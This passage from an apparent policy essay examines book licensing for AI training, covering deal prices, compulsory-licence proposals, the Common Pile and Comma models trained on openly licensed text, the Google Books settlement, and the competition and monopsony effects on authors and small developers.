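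Among the identified buyers, Microsoft reportedly bought training licences from both HarperCollins and Taylor & Francis, while smaller companies, such as Wiley's specialist customers, mostly appear to have bought licences for retrieval. No small developer is publicly known to have licensed a large general list of books for training. Price may be the reason, but many small developers may not want such a licence, because they adapt existing models instead of training their own from scratch.

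García proposes a compulsory licence that would take effect only after a period of exclusive dealing, perhaps six months. Lawmakers would set unattractive terms to encourage content owners to sell to more than one developer voluntarily. The known book deals are already non-exclusive, so this would rarely affect authors. Peukert proposes letting any developer train on copyrighted material from the web for a regulated fee, with larger companies paying more. A similar licence for books would affect authors much more than García's, because it would take away their right to refuse.

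### Training on openly licensed text

Peukert assumes that developers without licences have nothing as good to train on. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested a cheap alternative in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of text that anyone may use because it is either not under copyright or openly licensed. The 30 sources include scientific papers, government documents, computer code, Wikipedia and books. Most of the books are out of copyright or come from open-access publishers, so the collection contains very little modern trade writing.

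The researchers first trained identical small models on several datasets, using 28 billion tokens from each. Their collection produced better models than every other openly licensed dataset they tried, but FineWeb, a carefully filtered set of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The open collection beat FineWeb on academic and scientific knowledge but did much worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because it includes few personal blogs, hobby sites and tutorials.

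They then trained two larger models, called Comma, each with seven billion weights. The first was trained on one trillion tokens and beat models trained on unlicensed text with the same resources, including Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. The second was trained on two trillion tokens and was competitive with Llama 2. To reach that total, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests.

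A developer can therefore build a small model that is respectable, at least by 2023 standards, without paying for or scanning any books. The experiment does not show that this would work for the largest models, and there may not be enough text to train them. Eight terabytes is roughly two trillion tokens before filtering, a ninth of the 18 trillion that Microsoft cites. Meta told the Copyright Office that nobody had shown that licensed and public domain text was enough for a state-of-the-art model. Meta has an interest in that conclusion, but Comma does not disprove it.

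Much less openly licensed text is available in other languages. *The German Commons* (Schweter and Genêt, 2025) describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about 8 per cent of the Common Pile's size. In the Norwegian experiment described earlier, adding publishers' books and newspapers tended to improve the models. Developers working in smaller languages may therefore depend more on licences than those working in English, and they usually have less money for them.

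### Data and computing power

Most researchers who study competition in AI consider computing power a bigger obstacle than data. In *Competition in GenAI*, the European think tank cep calls computing power the most significant bottleneck. The think tank also found that competition between models had become stronger than it expected. Its concern about training data had risen only moderately, even though exclusive deals between AI companies and publishers were multiplying. Books make up only some of the training data, and the known book deals are not exclusive.

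Writing for the Mercatus Center, a US research centre that favours free markets, Abbott and Marar (2026) argue in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* that data is not currently a barrier because developers can get what they need from open datasets and commercial sellers. Their conclusion is plausible while fair use remains available, but it would be harder to defend if every copyrighted page needed a licence. Bruegel (2024), a think tank in Brussels, warned that strict copyright enforcement could further reduce the already scarce supply of affordable data.

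Licences can also add to advantages that large companies already have. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that a company's own user data, the data it licenses, the data it takes from the web and the data its models generate each make the others more useful. A company with millions of users could, for instance, see which subjects its model handles badly and license books on them, while a start-up with the same budget for books would have to guess which subjects to cover.

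The Copyright Office considered this a matter for competition law. It thought concerns about smaller developers should not be discounted, but that they did not change whether a particular use is fair. Competition authorities have been cautious. A European Commission (2024) staff paper, which is not an official position, lists data among the inputs that might raise competition concerns.

### Why a large developer might choose to pay

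The law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor suggest that large developers may benefit from paying for licences they don't need. Each deal is evidence of a licensing market, which makes it harder for the next developer to claim fair use. OpenAI trained its early models without paying, while a newcomer might have to pay from the start. Lemley and Noti-Victor call this "anticompetitive acquiescence" and compare it to music streaming, where established services paid arguably unnecessary royalties for years before Congress made them compulsory.

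Emily Oster's suspicion that Microsoft wanted to establish a price of $5,000 a book would fit this theory, but Microsoft's conduct in court does not. Microsoft has told Stein that such deals are isolated and establish no market, whereas a company trying to make its rivals pay would want him to find that a market exists. Large developers also keep training new models, so a rule requiring licences would cost them money too.

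Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that motives are hard to prove and that a company may just want to avoid a lawsuit. The deals could still have the effect they describe. If Judge Stein counts the Authors Guild's list of more than 120 licences as evidence of a market, a start-up that signed none of them will have a weaker defence. Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to give such deals little weight. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in copyright cases, and both would gain if judges took that advice.

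### The Google Books settlement

When Chin (2011) rejected the Google Books settlement in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, he considered the danger of giving one company privileged access to books. Google had by then scanned more than 12 million books. Under the terms he describes, Google would have paid at least $45 million for past scanning, with a minimum of $60 for each main work. It could then have sold online access to whole books and subscriptions to the collection, giving rightsholders 63 per cent of the revenue.

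The rights were non-exclusive, so any owner could have licensed the same book to one of Google's competitors. But many out-of-print books have owners whom nobody can find. The settlement would have treated their silence as permission for Google alone. Another company would have had to trace those owners or risk paying damages for every book it copied. Chin concluded that Google would have "a de facto monopoly over unclaimed works". The US Justice Department had argued that nobody could compete by selling a database without those works. Amazon and Microsoft were among the objectors.

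Chin also thought the settlement could strengthen Google's hold on internet search, because commercial rivals would have needed Google's consent to search the scanned books. *Federal Judge Rejects Amended Google Books Settlement* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports that the Justice Department separately objected to the arrangements for setting prices. Publishers would have let a common agent price all their books, which raises the same antitrust problem as a collecting society. Chin objected at least as much to the settlement letting Google sell entire books, when the case was about scanning and short excerpts, as he did to its effects on competition.

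The Anthropic settlement does not create the same problem, because it gives Anthropic no right to use any book in future. An opt-out licence could create it if a press included the books of authors who never replied and sold the list to only one developer, because competitors could not easily license those books. The press could avoid this by offering every buyer the same list on similar terms.

### Why free copying also favours large companies

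In 2015, the Second Circuit held that Google's scanning of books for search was fair use. Other companies could then rely on the same reasoning, but they still needed millions of books and the money to scan them. The blog Copyhype, which defends licensing, argues that collecting and cleaning data on this scale is expensive even without copyright. It gives the example of Anthropic, which hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to build a collection of professionally edited text that its competitors would not have.

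Buying and scanning the settlement's books would cost about $14.5 million, much less than most of the licence prices in the table but more than many start-ups could spend. Small developers also could not easily share this cost. Alsup approved Anthropic's scans partly because nobody outside the company received the files, so ten start-ups that wanted the same 482,460 books would each have to buy and scan them, for $145 million in total. Publishers could license one set of clean files to all ten. If each paid $10 a book, the total would be $48 million, a third as much, and the authors would receive some of it.

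Licensing does not always favour large companies. A cheap licence open to everyone would help small developers more than a right to scan books would, but they could not afford HarperCollins's price.

### Few buyers and low prices

Having fewer developers could also reduce what authors earn. In a monopsony, a market with one dominant buyer, that buyer can pay less because sellers have no good alternative. In the example with three developers, the author collected $900 from non-exclusive licences. If the two smaller developers went out of business, the author would lose $500 of that, and the remaining developer could bargain harder over the other $400.

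European, British and US competition authorities recognised this risk in their July 2024 *Joint Statement on Competition in Generative AI Foundation Models and AI Products*, where they observed that having a choice of buyers could limit monopsony power over content creators.

The clearest cases so far concern news websites and Google. A site that blocks Google's software disappears from search results, so it can hardly refuse to be copied. Google offers a setting meant to let sites stay in search while withholding their content from AI training. Jing (2026), in *Google Isn't Competing in AI on a Level Field*, argues that the setting does not work that way in practice, and that Google therefore gets text cheaply while rival developers have to compete for it.

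Singh (2026) reports in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* that between March and September 2026, US judge Amit Mehta dismissed three antitrust suits that newspapers, the education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske had brought against Google. Singh thinks a case based on Google's power as a buyer could succeed. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has opened an investigation into Meta's terms for using publishers' content (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers' content for AI*).

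Book authors are less exposed than news sites, because readers can find a novel without the author letting an AI company copy it. The nearest equivalent for books is the e-book store. Publishers would find it hard to leave Google Play and harder to leave Amazon, so either company could ask for AI rights as a condition of selling a book. Neither is known to have demanded training rights this way, but both have added AI features to e-books they sell.

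Publishers can become stronger sellers by merging. Clarke & Esposito put Emerald's annual sales at $85 million and estimate that Wiley bought it for about five times that, or around $425 million. A larger Wiley can ask developers for more, but its authors don't automatically share the gain. Weinberg (2024) argues that large media companies want the biggest possible share of the licensing money for themselves, not a standard that benefits everyone else. Mergers also leave academics with fewer publishers to choose from, which makes it harder for them to reject a 20 per cent share.
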